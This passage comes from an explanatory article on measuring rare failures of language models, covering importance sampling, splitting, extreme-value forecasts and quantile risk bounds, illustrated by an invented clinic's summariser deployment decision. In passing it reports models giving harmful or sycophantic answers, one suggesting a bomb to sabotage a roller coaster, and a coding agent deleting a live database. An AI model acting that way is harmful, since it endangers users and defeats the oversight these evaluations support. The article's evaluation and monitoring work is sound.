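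The 156-fold saving also depended on having the model answer each problem 16 times and counting only the majority answer. With four answers per problem, the saving on the same template was about 1.1-fold. A majority vote removes random slips and leaves the errors a model makes consistently, which are the ones that cluster. Kim and colleagues expect their method to work less well without a majority vote, as when a summariser writes only one summary per message.

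The estimates distinguished between models that an ordinary test could not separate. On one template, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen's failure rate was 0.0614%, 2.4 times gpt-oss-20b's rate of 0.0254%.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied much rarer events in much smaller models. It estimated how often a random input would make a model choose one particular token (a word or part of a word) as the next in a text. Wu and Hilton used about 4.3 billion runs to measure the true rates, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling did better than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal values.

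However, importance sampling can only count failures it finds, and it is sometimes easier to estimate a failure's probability than to find an example. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces one specific code is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that code is easy to calculate because the codes behave like random numbers.

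### Rare outputs to the same input

A model can also fail once in thousands of answers to the same input. Angell and colleagues found this in all five models they tested with harmful requests. Olmo-3-7B, the safest, answered 0.3% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each. After 10,000 answers per request, it had answered 17.9% of them harmfully at least once. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B when each model gave few answers per request, but more after about 1,000.

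To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, the team drew answers from an altered version of the model that produces harmful answers more often. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the original model was a thousand times less likely than the altered one to write a given harmful answer, that answer counted as a thousandth of a failure.

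This method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. It also worked for hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which the team tested with 20 harmless but leading questions each. The reduction in answers was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

These estimates are hard to check for the rarest failures. The team compared them with 10,000 ordinary answers per request, which would contain only one failure on average if the rate were 1 in 10,000. The paper reports a probability of five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which is too small to confirm with any feasible amount of ordinary sampling.

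One rewording of that request, which kept its meaning, raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000. This was the most harmful of 25 rewordings, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common. A hospital that measured the failure rate for one patient's message very precisely would still know little about the rate when another patient described the same complaint in different words.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, extended this approach to events as rare as one in a billion. They tested it on two small models, using more than 300 events, such as the appearance of certain tokens, whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the altered model. Estimates from 128 outputs were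 still rough. On the smaller model, 95% were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

Yang and colleagues also warn that an estimate can look reliable when it isn't, because the observed weights cannot show whether the sampler has missed a route to failure. Suppose a coding agent can destroy a database either by deleting it or by restoring an old backup over it. If the altered model learns only to delete, nearly every failure in the test will be a deletion, and the weights of those failures may be very similar. The estimate will then look precise even though it leaves out the overwritten databases.

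### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Another approach breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ are increasingly severe events, each of which includes the next, then

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1) \times P(F_2 \mid F_1) \times \cdots \times P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 might consist of four steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and measuring a probability of 1 in 10 takes only a few hundred runs.

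Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method, which they call RareTrap, to measure how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers. Such answers mostly waste money, but the procedure would be the same for a more dangerous failure. To estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would reach 20,000 tokens, the team began with 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens. The team made small random changes to the prompts behind those answers, keeping a change only if the new answer was still at least that long. The longest tenth of the new set had at least 1,719 tokens, and the next round raised the threshold to 8,118. In the last set, about a third of the answers reached 20,000, so the estimate was

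$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 \approx 0.000335$$

This took 3,700 runs. With plain sampling, the same number would have produced only one such answer on average.

RareTrap needs only a model's replies, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret. But it also needs a mathematical description of the prompts, so that it can change them at random and still calculate how probable they are. The team therefore generated prompts artificially, by drawing random numbers and converting them into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small language model. People rarely write prompts like that. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of them, and Phi-4-reasoning reached the length limit on all 200 of its prompts.

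The estimate also depends on the choice of small model. Replacing one with another changed the estimated rate of extreme repetition for Qwen3.8-27B from about 5% to 0.09%. Eshra and colleagues describe their probabilities as reference values for comparing models, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". A deployment simulation is much closer to real use, but its estimates become imprecise when failures are very rare.

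Splitting also requires a score for how close each output came to failing. Token count works when the failure is an answer that reaches 20,000 tokens, but a summary either keeps the word "not" or loses it. If nearly all summaries score 0 for severity, the evaluator can't pick out the worst tenth and start from there. Yang and colleagues similarly point out that no obvious score measures how close an agent's harmless run came to deleting important data.

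The same idea can apply to partly written answers. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) paused a model at intervals, copied the drafts that seemed to be heading towards a failure and dropped some of the others. They weighted each remaining draft to keep the final estimate unbiased. On one prompt with a failure rate of about 1 in 80,000, the best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. When the team judged the drafts only by how toxic they already were, the method was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, because early drafts gave little sign of how they would end.

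The main advantage of the draft-splitting method is that its samples remain useful if the definition of a failure changes. When the team broadened the definition after sampling, Angell and colleagues' method underestimated the new rate by 58%, while the draft-splitting method was off by between 1% and 14%. A hospital could reuse its old results if its doctors later decided that a missing dose counts as severe.

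### Extrapolating from the worst results

Extrapolation uses the worst results in a test to predict how bad the worst results would be with many more inputs. It draws on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three types of distribution.

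Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution. They first estimate the probability $p$ that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

$$\log P(\psi > t) \approx at + b$$

Setting the left-hand side to $\log(1/n)$ and solving for $t$ gives the score to expect from the worst of about $n$ queries.

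Imagine a code generator tested on 1,000 tasks, with many runs of each. The riskiest 1% of tasks have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a program that deletes data, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. These chances are $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, so the exponent has shrunk in size by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the scores follow a straight line, it will shrink by another quarter each time the number of tasks grows tenfold, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The worst of 10,000 tasks would then have a chance of about 1 in 180, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 50.

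Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. To save computing time, the team mostly measured the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence. A smaller experiment, which sampled at least 100 full answers per request, had an average error of about a factor of 1.5.

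*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind these forecasts. The highest scores must follow a straight line, and the test must be large enough to include every kind of failure that matters. When both hold, the forecasts tend to be slightly too high, which is safer than being too low.

If the test misses a rare but severe kind of failure, the forecast can be far too low. Suppose one task in 20,000 asks the code generator to tidy up an old database, and its program deletes live data half the time. The 1,000 test tasks have a 95% chance of including no such request, but 100,000 real tasks will include about five. The worst task would then have a 1 in 2 chance of deleting data, not the 1 in 50 forecast. Fitting a better curve to the same ten points would not reveal the problem, but a larger test might, as might a programmer who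 thinks to test old databases.

The shape of the tail is also hard to estimate. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how quickly the most toxic outputs become rarer as toxicity increases. A slower decline means a heavier tail. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, disturbing the model's input appeared to make the tail much heavier, and the fit passed a standard check. With 30,000 prompts, the difference almost disappeared.

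Zhou also found that a toxicity score limited to between 0 and 1 made the tail look much heavier than it was. Spreading out the scores near the limits fixed this. Medical severity scales have limits too, but they usually have only a few levels, so the same correction wouldn't work. An evaluator would do better to extrapolate each message's probability of a severe failure, as Jones and colleagues do, than to extrapolate the severity scores.

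### Which failures researchers have measured

The table shows what each team measured and what an evaluator needs to use its method.

| Study | Failures measured | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Wrong answers to maths problems | Inputs with replaceable parts, and an automatic check |
| Wu and Hilton | One particular next token, in tiny models | The model's internals |
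| Angell and colleagues | Harmful, sycophantic or hallucinated answers | The model's internals |
| Yang and colleagues | Events with known probabilities, such as certain tokens | The model's internals |
| Eshra and colleagues | Very long or repetitive answers | The model's replies |
| Liu and colleagues | Toxic stories and harmful answers | The model's internals |
| Jones and colleagues | Dangerous information, and bad choices in multiple-choice questions | Each query's failure probability |

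None of these seven studies tested medical summaries or generated code. Angell and colleagues' hallucination test comes closest, but its questions had no source text to summarise. Kim and colleagues say that code generation and medical questions still need this kind of evaluation. Wu and Hilton suggest "writes buggy code" as an event to measure, using another language model to check the code for bugs.

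Kim and colleagues' method is probably the most practical for a hospital that buys access to a commercial model. Doctors could write templates based on real messages, with replaceable drugs, ages, doses and negations, and the cross-entropy method could search for the combinations that cause severe failures. This would give a failure rate for those templates. To estimate the rate for real patients, the hospital would also need to know how often each combination occurs in practice, and the estimate would still exclude every message that fits no template.

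Checking the answers would be harder than in maths, because most of a model judge's flags are likely to be false alarms when failures are this rare. The cross-entropy method would then mostly favour messages that confuse the judge. Doctors would therefore need to confirm the flagged failures in every round before the method used them to choose the next messages.

Code is easier to check automatically. Comparing a system's files before and after a test run may miss some kinds of damage, but it rarely shows a deletion that didn't happen.

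### Proof instead of sampling

An evaluator can check code for some failures without sampling. A *formal proof* shows mathematically that a program has a stated property, and a computer checks every step. The proof covers every input within its stated scope, however rare. This is especially valuable for security, because an attacker will deliberately choose an input that almost never occurs by chance.

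Suppose a developer proves that the clinic's program for unpacking scanned letters cannot crash with a memory error on any archive up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger archives or any property that nobody specified, so the program could still file every letter under the wrong patient. To rule that out, someone would have to define the right patient precisely enough for a computer to check, including what to do when two patients have the same name. If that definition is wrong, a program proved to meet it will still misfile letters.

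Memory errors are easy to specify, but coding agents already avoid them more often than other security flaws. The agents did worst on privacy, where a proof would first require someone to specify which information is private.

A proof also covers only one program, so the next program the model writes would need its own. A developer could require a proof with every program and reject any program without one. The model might still fail often, but its failures on the specified property would lead to rejections, which are common enough to count in an ordinary test.

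Much less can be proved about medical summaries. A simple program can check that every drug name in a message also appears in the summary, but a summary written as a ten-word question has to leave out most of the message. Nobody has a formal definition of which omissions would change a doctor's answer, so a hospital still has to rely on sampling for those failures.

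## Selecting a prompt or model and deciding whether to deploy it

A clinic that tests 20 versions of a summariser is more likely to approve a dangerous one by luck than a clinic that tests only one. Prompt Risk Control, the method that Zollo and colleagues developed, allows for this. They designed it for choosing a prompt, meaning the standing instructions and worked examples that a developer adds to every input, but the same steps would work for choosing a model:

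1. The developer lists the candidate prompts and sets a limit on a risk measure, such as an average loss of 0.3 over the worst 5% of outputs.
2. The model answers the same validation inputs with each prompt, and a judge or program gives every output a loss.
3. For each prompt, the developer calculates an upper confidence bound on the whole quantile function. This is a curve that lies on or above the true quantiles at every level at once, with a stated probability.
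4. The developer calculates the risk measure from that curve instead of from the observed losses, and rejects every prompt that exceeds the limit.
5. Among the remaining prompts, the developer picks the one that performs best on another score, such as average helpfulness.

For a prompt $p$, step 4 uses the formula

$$\hat{R}(p) = \int_0^1 \psi(u)\,B_p(u)\,du$$

Here $B_p(u)$ is the upper bound on the quantile at level $u$, and $\psi(u)$ is the measure's weight on that level. For the average loss of the worst 5% (CVaR), $\psi(u)$ is 20 when $u$ is above 0.95 and 0 when it is below.

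With 95% probability, for example, every prompt that passes really is within the limit. This guarantee covers all the passing prompts together, so the developer can use the same validation data in step 5. But each prompt needs a stricter bound. With 20 prompts, each one needs 99.75% confidence instead of 95%, which raises the number of failure-free cases required for a 1% limit from 299 to 597. The developer also has to fix the list of prompts in advance. If somebody rewrites a prompt after reading its failures, the new version needs new validation data.

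Setting a limit on the tail loss and choosing the prompt with the best average performance within it is often better than choosing the prompt with the lowest tail loss. *Quantile Risk Control*, the source of the bounds, includes an experiment on an image classifier with an adjustable cut-off. Choosing the cut-off with the lowest bound on the tail average, instead of the lowest bound on the mean, reduced the tail bound from 0.664 to 0.627 but raised the mean bound from 0.156 to 0.353. A developer who only needs the tail average to stay below 0.7 would have no reason to accept the higher mean bound, because both cut-offs meet that limit.

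### What 500 cases can bound

The simplest way to bound a quantile function is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which uses the same margin at every level. For $n$ cases and an accepted chance of error $\delta$, the margin is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 500 cases and 95% confidence, the margin added to the quantile level is 5.5 percentage points. To bound the 90% quantile, the evaluator takes roughly the 95.5% quantile of the test losses. To bound the 95% quantile, the evaluator would need the 100.5% quantile, which doesn't exist, so the bound is the worst loss on the scale. The method therefore gives no useful bound on any quantile above about 94.5%, or on the average loss of the worst 5%, even if all 500 outputs were perfect.

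Four times as many cases would only halve the margin. This method requires about 15,000 cases to give any useful bound on the 99% quantile, compared with 299 for a method that bounds only that quantile.

The margin is much wider than necessary in the tail because it must also cover the median, where random variation is largest. In a test of 500 cases, the share of losses below the true median has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. For the 99% quantile, the standard deviation is 0.44 points, so a margin of 5.5 points is about 12 times as large.

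The *Berk–Jones* bound instead uses a different margin for each loss in the sorted list. For any loss distribution, we know how far the true quantile level of a given loss, such as the tenth-highest, can vary by chance. Taken alone, the highest of 500 losses is at least the 99.4% quantile with 95% confidence. The Berk–Jones margins are somewhat wider because they must all hold at once. *Quantile Risk Control* introduces a truncated version that ignores the low losses, which a tail measure doesn't use, so it can bound the high ones more tightly.

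In another image test, the researchers used 500 photographs to choose among 500 cut-offs and bounded the average loss of the worst tenth on a scale from 0 to 1. Two versions of the simplest approach gave bounds of 1.0 and 0.971. The Berk–Jones bounds were much lower, at 0.453 for the ordinary version and 0.419 for the truncated one. The actual average for the worst tenth was about 0.21, so even the best bound was about twice the actual loss.

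*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) offers a tighter bound. The method sorts the test losses and uses them as the edges of bins. If future cases come from the same population, every possible set of bin counts for their losses is equally likely. For example, two test losses create three bins, and two future losses can fall into them in six equally likely sets of counts. The evaluator draws many sets of counts at random, assumes that each future loss is the highest its bin allows, and calculates the risk measure each time. The bound is a high quantile of the results.

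On photographs of everyday objects, with 200 test cases, the new method left the tail average a mean of 0.08 from the limit, while the truncated Berk–Jones method left it 0.33 away. Because the older method was too cautious, its classifier listed twice as many possible objects per photograph. Chen and colleagues' main method, whose guarantee holds only as the number of cases grows, stayed within the limit in 84% of trials, which Shi and colleagues count as a failure. Shi and colleagues tested only image and emotion classifiers, so it is unclear how much their bound would help with generated text.

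A better formula can't make up for too little data. Suppose all 500 summaries in a test have a loss of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Up to 0.6% of future summaries could still have a loss of 1, so the upper bound on the average loss of the worst 1% is at least 0.6.

### What the Prompt Risk Control experiments bounded

Zollo and colleagues tried their method on three tasks with models available in 2023. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but readers can easily misunderstand what they cover.

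| | Chatbot | Code generation | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | Anthropic's questions on helpfulness and harmlessness | MBPP | MeQSum |
| Model | Flan-T5-XXL | CodeLlama-7b | Falcon 40B Instruct |
| Loss | Toxicity, scored by Detoxify | 1 if all ten attempts fail, otherwise 0 | 1 minus the ROUGE-L score |
| Measure bounded | 92.5% quantile | Mean | Gini coefficient |
| Validation cases | 3,500 | 500 | 500 |

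For the chatbot, the team compared 20 prompts. It wanted 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of answers would have a toxicity of 0.05 or less. On new questions, the prompt with the best average helpfulness broke this limit, while the most helpful of the prompts that had passed the team's test stayed within it. When asked how to sabotage a roller coaster and kill everyone on it, the model suggested a bomb with the first prompt and refused with the second. The limit still allows up to 7.5% of answers to have any level of toxicity.

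In the coding experiment, the team bounded the average error of one prompt, with and without three worked examples, and did not select among prompts or models. Under the pass@10 loss, a set of ten programs would count as a complete success even if only one worked and the other nine deleted the user's files.

For medical questions, the team required a Gini coefficient of at most 0.33. The chosen prompt spread the losses more evenly than the one with the best ROUGE-L score, but had a lower average score. A prompt that performed equally badly for everyone could also meet this requirement.

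One of the worked examples the team gave the model also shows how unreliable the underlying loss is. A patient asks about drinking alcohol while taking ampicillin, but the expert summary says amoxicillin instead. The two antibiotics are closely related, so the advice would probably be the same. But if this summary were the reference in a test, a model would get a higher ROUGE score for repeating the wrong drug than for naming the right one.

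The paper therefore did not bound worst-case loss in either medical summarisation or code generation. The method could do so with enough cases and a loss that measures harm. It can also return no acceptable prompt. When Zollo and colleagues tried summarising news articles, average losses were already between 0.80 and 0.85 out of 1, so the tail bounds were too close to 1 to be informative.

### When validation data differ from real use

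All these bounds assume that the validation cases come from the same population as future ones. A hospital may have graded summaries only from last summer, when patients wrote about heat exhaustion, but want to use the model in flu season. Zollo and colleagues propose a correction that needs graded cases from the old population but only ungraded messages from the new one.

The evaluator trains a classifier to tell old messages from new ones and uses it to estimate how much more or less common each kind has become. Suppose flu messages have risen from 5% of the total to 20%. Each message's weight is its kind's new share divided by its old share, so flu messages have a weight of 20/5, or 4, and the others have a weight of 80/95, or about 0.84. The evaluator keeps each old case with a probability equal to its weight divided by the highest weight. From 1,000 old cases, this keeps all 50 flu messages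 and about 200 of the other 950, so flu makes up 20% of the new set. The evaluator then calculates the quantile bound from these 250 cases and raises it to allow for errors in the weights.

The team tested this by using 40,000 scored chatbot questions to bound the toxicity of answers to nearly 39,000 deliberately harmful ones. Without the correction, the bound on the median toxicity was 0.00078, which was too low because the observed median was 0.00083. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held but was almost 19 times the observed median. It also has only 90% confidence, because the weights and the quantile bound each have a 5% chance of error.

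The correction is much less useful for the tail. Allowing for errors in the weights shifts the quantile curve by $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the width of the widest confidence interval for any weight. With a width of 0.05, the shift is 5.3 percentage points, so the method gives no useful bound above the 94.7% quantile, however many cases the evaluator has.

Reweighting also assumes that the model does equally well on the same message in both populations, and that the old cases include every kind of new message. It cannot show how a summariser handles a drug that came onto the market after the hospital collected its data. A hospital that can grade several hundred recent messages should usually do that instead.

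### Training a model for its worst outputs

If no prompt passes, a developer can retrain the model. A common method of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model learns to write answers that get a high score from a reward model, which predicts people's preferences. This training ordinarily raises the average reward across all answers, but a risk-averse version raises the average reward of only the worst answers to each prompt, such as the worst tenth.

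Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model in which the user can adjust that share without retraining. For a reward $G$ and a share $a$, they use a known formula for the average of the lowest rewards:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a = \max_{\eta}\left\{\eta - \frac{1}{a}\,E\big[\max(\eta - G,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

The best value of $\eta$ is the reward that separates the worst share of answers from the rest. During training, a small extra network learns this threshold while the main model learns to improve answers that score below it.

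One task was to complete film reviews as positively as possible, with scores from 0 to 1. The table compares the adjustable model with two models trained using an earlier method, each for a fixed share.

| Training | Average of the worst 20% | Average of the worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, for the worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed, for the worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable, set to the share in each column | 0.67 | 0.90 |

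Training for the worst 10% raised the tail score by 0.37, more than doubling it, but lowered the broader average by 0.10. The drop could easily be due to chance, because the standard deviation across five training runs was about 0.25. The gain is harder to explain that way. On the other two tasks, avoiding harmful text and avoiding toxic text, the model trained for the worst 10% did better on both measures. So the evidence that this training lowers average quality comes from one task and is fairly weak.

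However, each task measured only one quality, so an answer could have become less helpful without losing points. The main results also come from automatic scores of a very small model, with 70 million parameters. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters but did no human evaluation.

For a summariser, the bigger problem may be that this training defines the tail as the worst answers to each prompt, so it targets random failures. If a model always drops the "not" from "not taking warfarin", its best and worst summaries of that message are equally bad, and the training gives such messages no extra weight. A hospital with that problem needs more training examples of those messages. In either case, the retrained model needs the same tests as any other candidate.

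### An invented deployment decision

Suppose a group of clinics receives 10,000 patient messages a month. Nurses currently condense each one into a short question for a doctor, and the managers are considering a language model for the job. In last year's audit, about 0.4% of the nurses' summaries had a severe failure.

Before testing anything, the managers write down three conditions. The model's severe failure rate must be at most 0.4%, with 95% confidence. The model must do at least as well as the nurses on the same messages. And doctors must rate at least 80% of its summaries as useful.

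The usefulness condition matters because a useless system can meet almost any safety limit. Chen and colleagues note that a model can stay within any limit by declining to answer, and Shi and colleagues give the example of a tumour detector that marks every pixel of the scan. A summariser could similarly avoid every omission by copying the whole message.

The clinics test three prompts on 3,000 randomly chosen recent messages. Doctors grade the summaries without knowing who or what wrote them. Grading all 12,000 summaries, including the nurses' versions, costs £60,000 at £5 each. The upper bounds in the table allow for there being three candidates.

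| Prompt | Severe failures | Upper bound on the rate | Useful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the shortest possible question | 9 (0.30%) | 0.59% | 94% |
| Write a short question, but keep drugs, doses and negations | 3 (0.10%) | 0.31% | 90% |
| Fill in a fixed form | 2 (0.07%) | 0.26% | 83% |

The shortest summaries are the most popular, and their observed failure rate is under the limit, but the upper bound on their true failure rate is not. The other two prompts pass, and the managers choose the one that keeps drugs, doses and negations because doctors find its summaries more useful than the forms the other prompt produces.

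The nurses have 11 severe failures on the same messages. Both the nurse and the model fail on one message, only the model fails on two, and only the nurse fails on ten. If the two were equally likely to fail severely, a result at least this favourable to the model would occur about 2% of the time. The true chance is somewhat higher because the managers had already picked this prompt for its results, but the model is probably safer than the nurses.

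Only 240 of the messages came from patients writing in a second language. The model had no severe failures on them, but its true rate of severe failures for this group could still be as high as about 1.2%. The managers therefore keep the nurses for this group until the model has summarised another 750 such messages without a severe failure.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying the model also has drawbacks. At the rates in the test, the nurses would produce about 37 severe failures a month and the model about 10. Spending three more months on a larger test would therefore mean about 80 additional severe failures, without subtracting any that doctors catch. If each summary takes three minutes, the nurses also spend 500 hours a month writing them, which they could use to phone patients.

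The comparison would be quite different if doctors currently read every message themselves, because the summariser would then add a new way to miss the warfarin and its main benefit would be saving time. An evaluator therefore has to compare the model with what it would replace.

The test also leaves out how nurses handle urgent messages. A nurse who reads about chest pain will probably phone the patient instead of writing a question for the doctor. Before the clinics replace the nurses, they need another way to pick out urgent messages and a separate test of how many it misses.

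### What a reviewer can be relied on to catch

The decision so far deliberately does not count on a doctor's review to catch the model's errors. A doctor who reads only the summary cannot notice that it leaves out a drug, and reading every original message would take up much of the time saved. The emergency department trial also found that doctors caught some kinds of error far more reliably than others, so assuming a single catch rate would be misleading.

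The clinics can measure the catch rate by planting errors. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, recommend testing the people who approve an AI agent's actions by occasionally inserting a wrong proposal and blocking it before it can take effect. They also suggest recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If the records show that reviewers approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as working without approval of each action, even if its settings require that approval.

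Suppose the clinics plant 100 omissions and the doctors catch 60. With 95% confidence, the doctors' true catch rate is at least about half. At the model's upper bound of 0.31%, there could be up to 31 severe failures a month, so about 15 could get past the doctors. Confidence in that figure is only 90%, since either bound could be wrong. The estimate also depends on the planted errors being as hard to notice as real ones, and on the doctors not reading more carefully because they know about the test.

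The clinics could help the doctors more by having a simple program list, beside the summary, every drug and allergy in the message. A doctor could then spot a missing drug without opening the message. The program would not catch a summary that drops the word "not", so the clinics should plant errors of that kind separately.

Limiting what a coding agent can do may be safer than relying on review. Replit's assistant, for example, could not have deleted a live database without permission to delete data. Hsu and colleagues rank 12 kinds of action by how reversible they are. Drafting code for a person is fully reversible, merging it is partly reversible, and changing a live system is irreversible. For platforms where staff build many agents, they recommend software that makes forbidden actions impossible, so that safety doesn't depend on a written policy.

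### Monitoring and retesting

After deployment, the clinics have doctors check 200 randomly chosen summaries a month against the original messages. This will quickly detect only a large increase in the severe failure rate. If the rate rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, the next month's sample has an 87% chance of including at least one severe failure. If the rate only doubles, the chance is 33%, which is hard to distinguish from the 18% chance with no change.

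The clinics can get an earlier warning by tracking more common signals, such as minor errors, missing drug names and the share of messages about each subject. They can also rerun the same 500 difficult messages every week, because a sudden change in the summaries may mean the supplier has altered the model. Zollo and colleagues say their method works with a commercial model only if nobody changes the model without the user's knowledge.

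Doctors and patients should also have an easy way to report errors. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, now accepts reports of AI errors from healthcare providers (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). By sharing reports, hospitals could spot a kind of failure that each sees only once.

Hsu and colleagues propose that every approval have an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it. Their list includes a change of model that could affect the tested behaviour, a new area of use and the removal of an important safeguard. If the clinics changed models, they would need to test again with fresh messages. To meet the 0.4% limit again, the chosen prompt would need about 750 messages without a severe failure, or about 1,200 with one. The clinics should decide how many messages to use before the test begins. They may also want to test all three prompts again,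 because the best prompt for the old model may not be the best for the new one.

This would be expensive if the supplier updated its model every month. The clinics could ask for a version that stays fixed for a year, but they would then have to wait for improvements.

### What safety standards require

Safety standards mostly specify how to manage risk and let the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and to keep collecting information after a product is on sale. IEC 62304, which covers medical-device software, requires a more rigorous development process when a failure could cause death or serious injury. Neither standard sets a maximum failure rate for a summariser, and whether a summariser counts as a medical device depends on its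 intended use and the country.

General AI standards leave the same gap. Hsu and colleagues compared several of them with what a bank would need to know about a particular agent:

| Standard or law | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (United States) | A structure and vocabulary for managing AI risk | Any metric, threshold or benchmark |
| EU AI Act | Risk categories, and duties such as logging and human oversight for high-risk uses | How reliable a system is in operation |
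| ISO/IEC 42001 | Outside certification of an organisation's system for managing AI | How any particular agent behaves |

Their own proposal would fill part of this gap by setting pass-or-fail minimums before the test. A good average can't make up for missing one. The proposal also separates claims an organisation has only stated from those it has tested itself and those an independent assessor has tested. But it is a working draft for finance, and experts in medicine would need to adapt it.

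For now, a hospital has to choose its own limit. A certificate for good risk management does not show that a summariser will keep a patient's warfarin prescription in the summary.

### A checklist for judging someone else's evaluation

1. Which outputs count as severe failures, and did the evaluators decide this before seeing the results? Ask for examples near the borderline.
2. Does the score measure harm? Word overlap and the share of tests passed do not.
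3. What is the denominator? A rate per sentence can look tiny when most documents contain an error.
4. How did the evaluators choose the cases? A failure rate applies to real use only if they took a random sample of it or can reweight the cases correctly.
5. How many different inputs did they test? If none failed, divide 3 by that number to get the approximate upper bound. Repeated runs and lightly edited copies don't count as new inputs.
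6. Does the evaluation give an upper confidence bound for the tail measure itself, and does the bound allow for every prompt, model and earlier attempt?
7. Did the tested system have the same model version, prompt, temperature, tools and permissions as the one on offer?
8. Who or what judged the outputs? For a model judge, look for expert checks of both the outputs it flagged and a random sample of the rest.
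9. How did people do on the same cases, with graders who didn't know which outputs were human?
10. How many cases came from each important group of patients or type of code?
11. If the evaluators estimated failures too rare to observe, what kind of failure would their method miss?
12. If the safety claim depends on human review, has anybody measured how many errors of each kind the reviewers catch?
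13. Which changes would make the results out of date, and who is responsible for noticing them?
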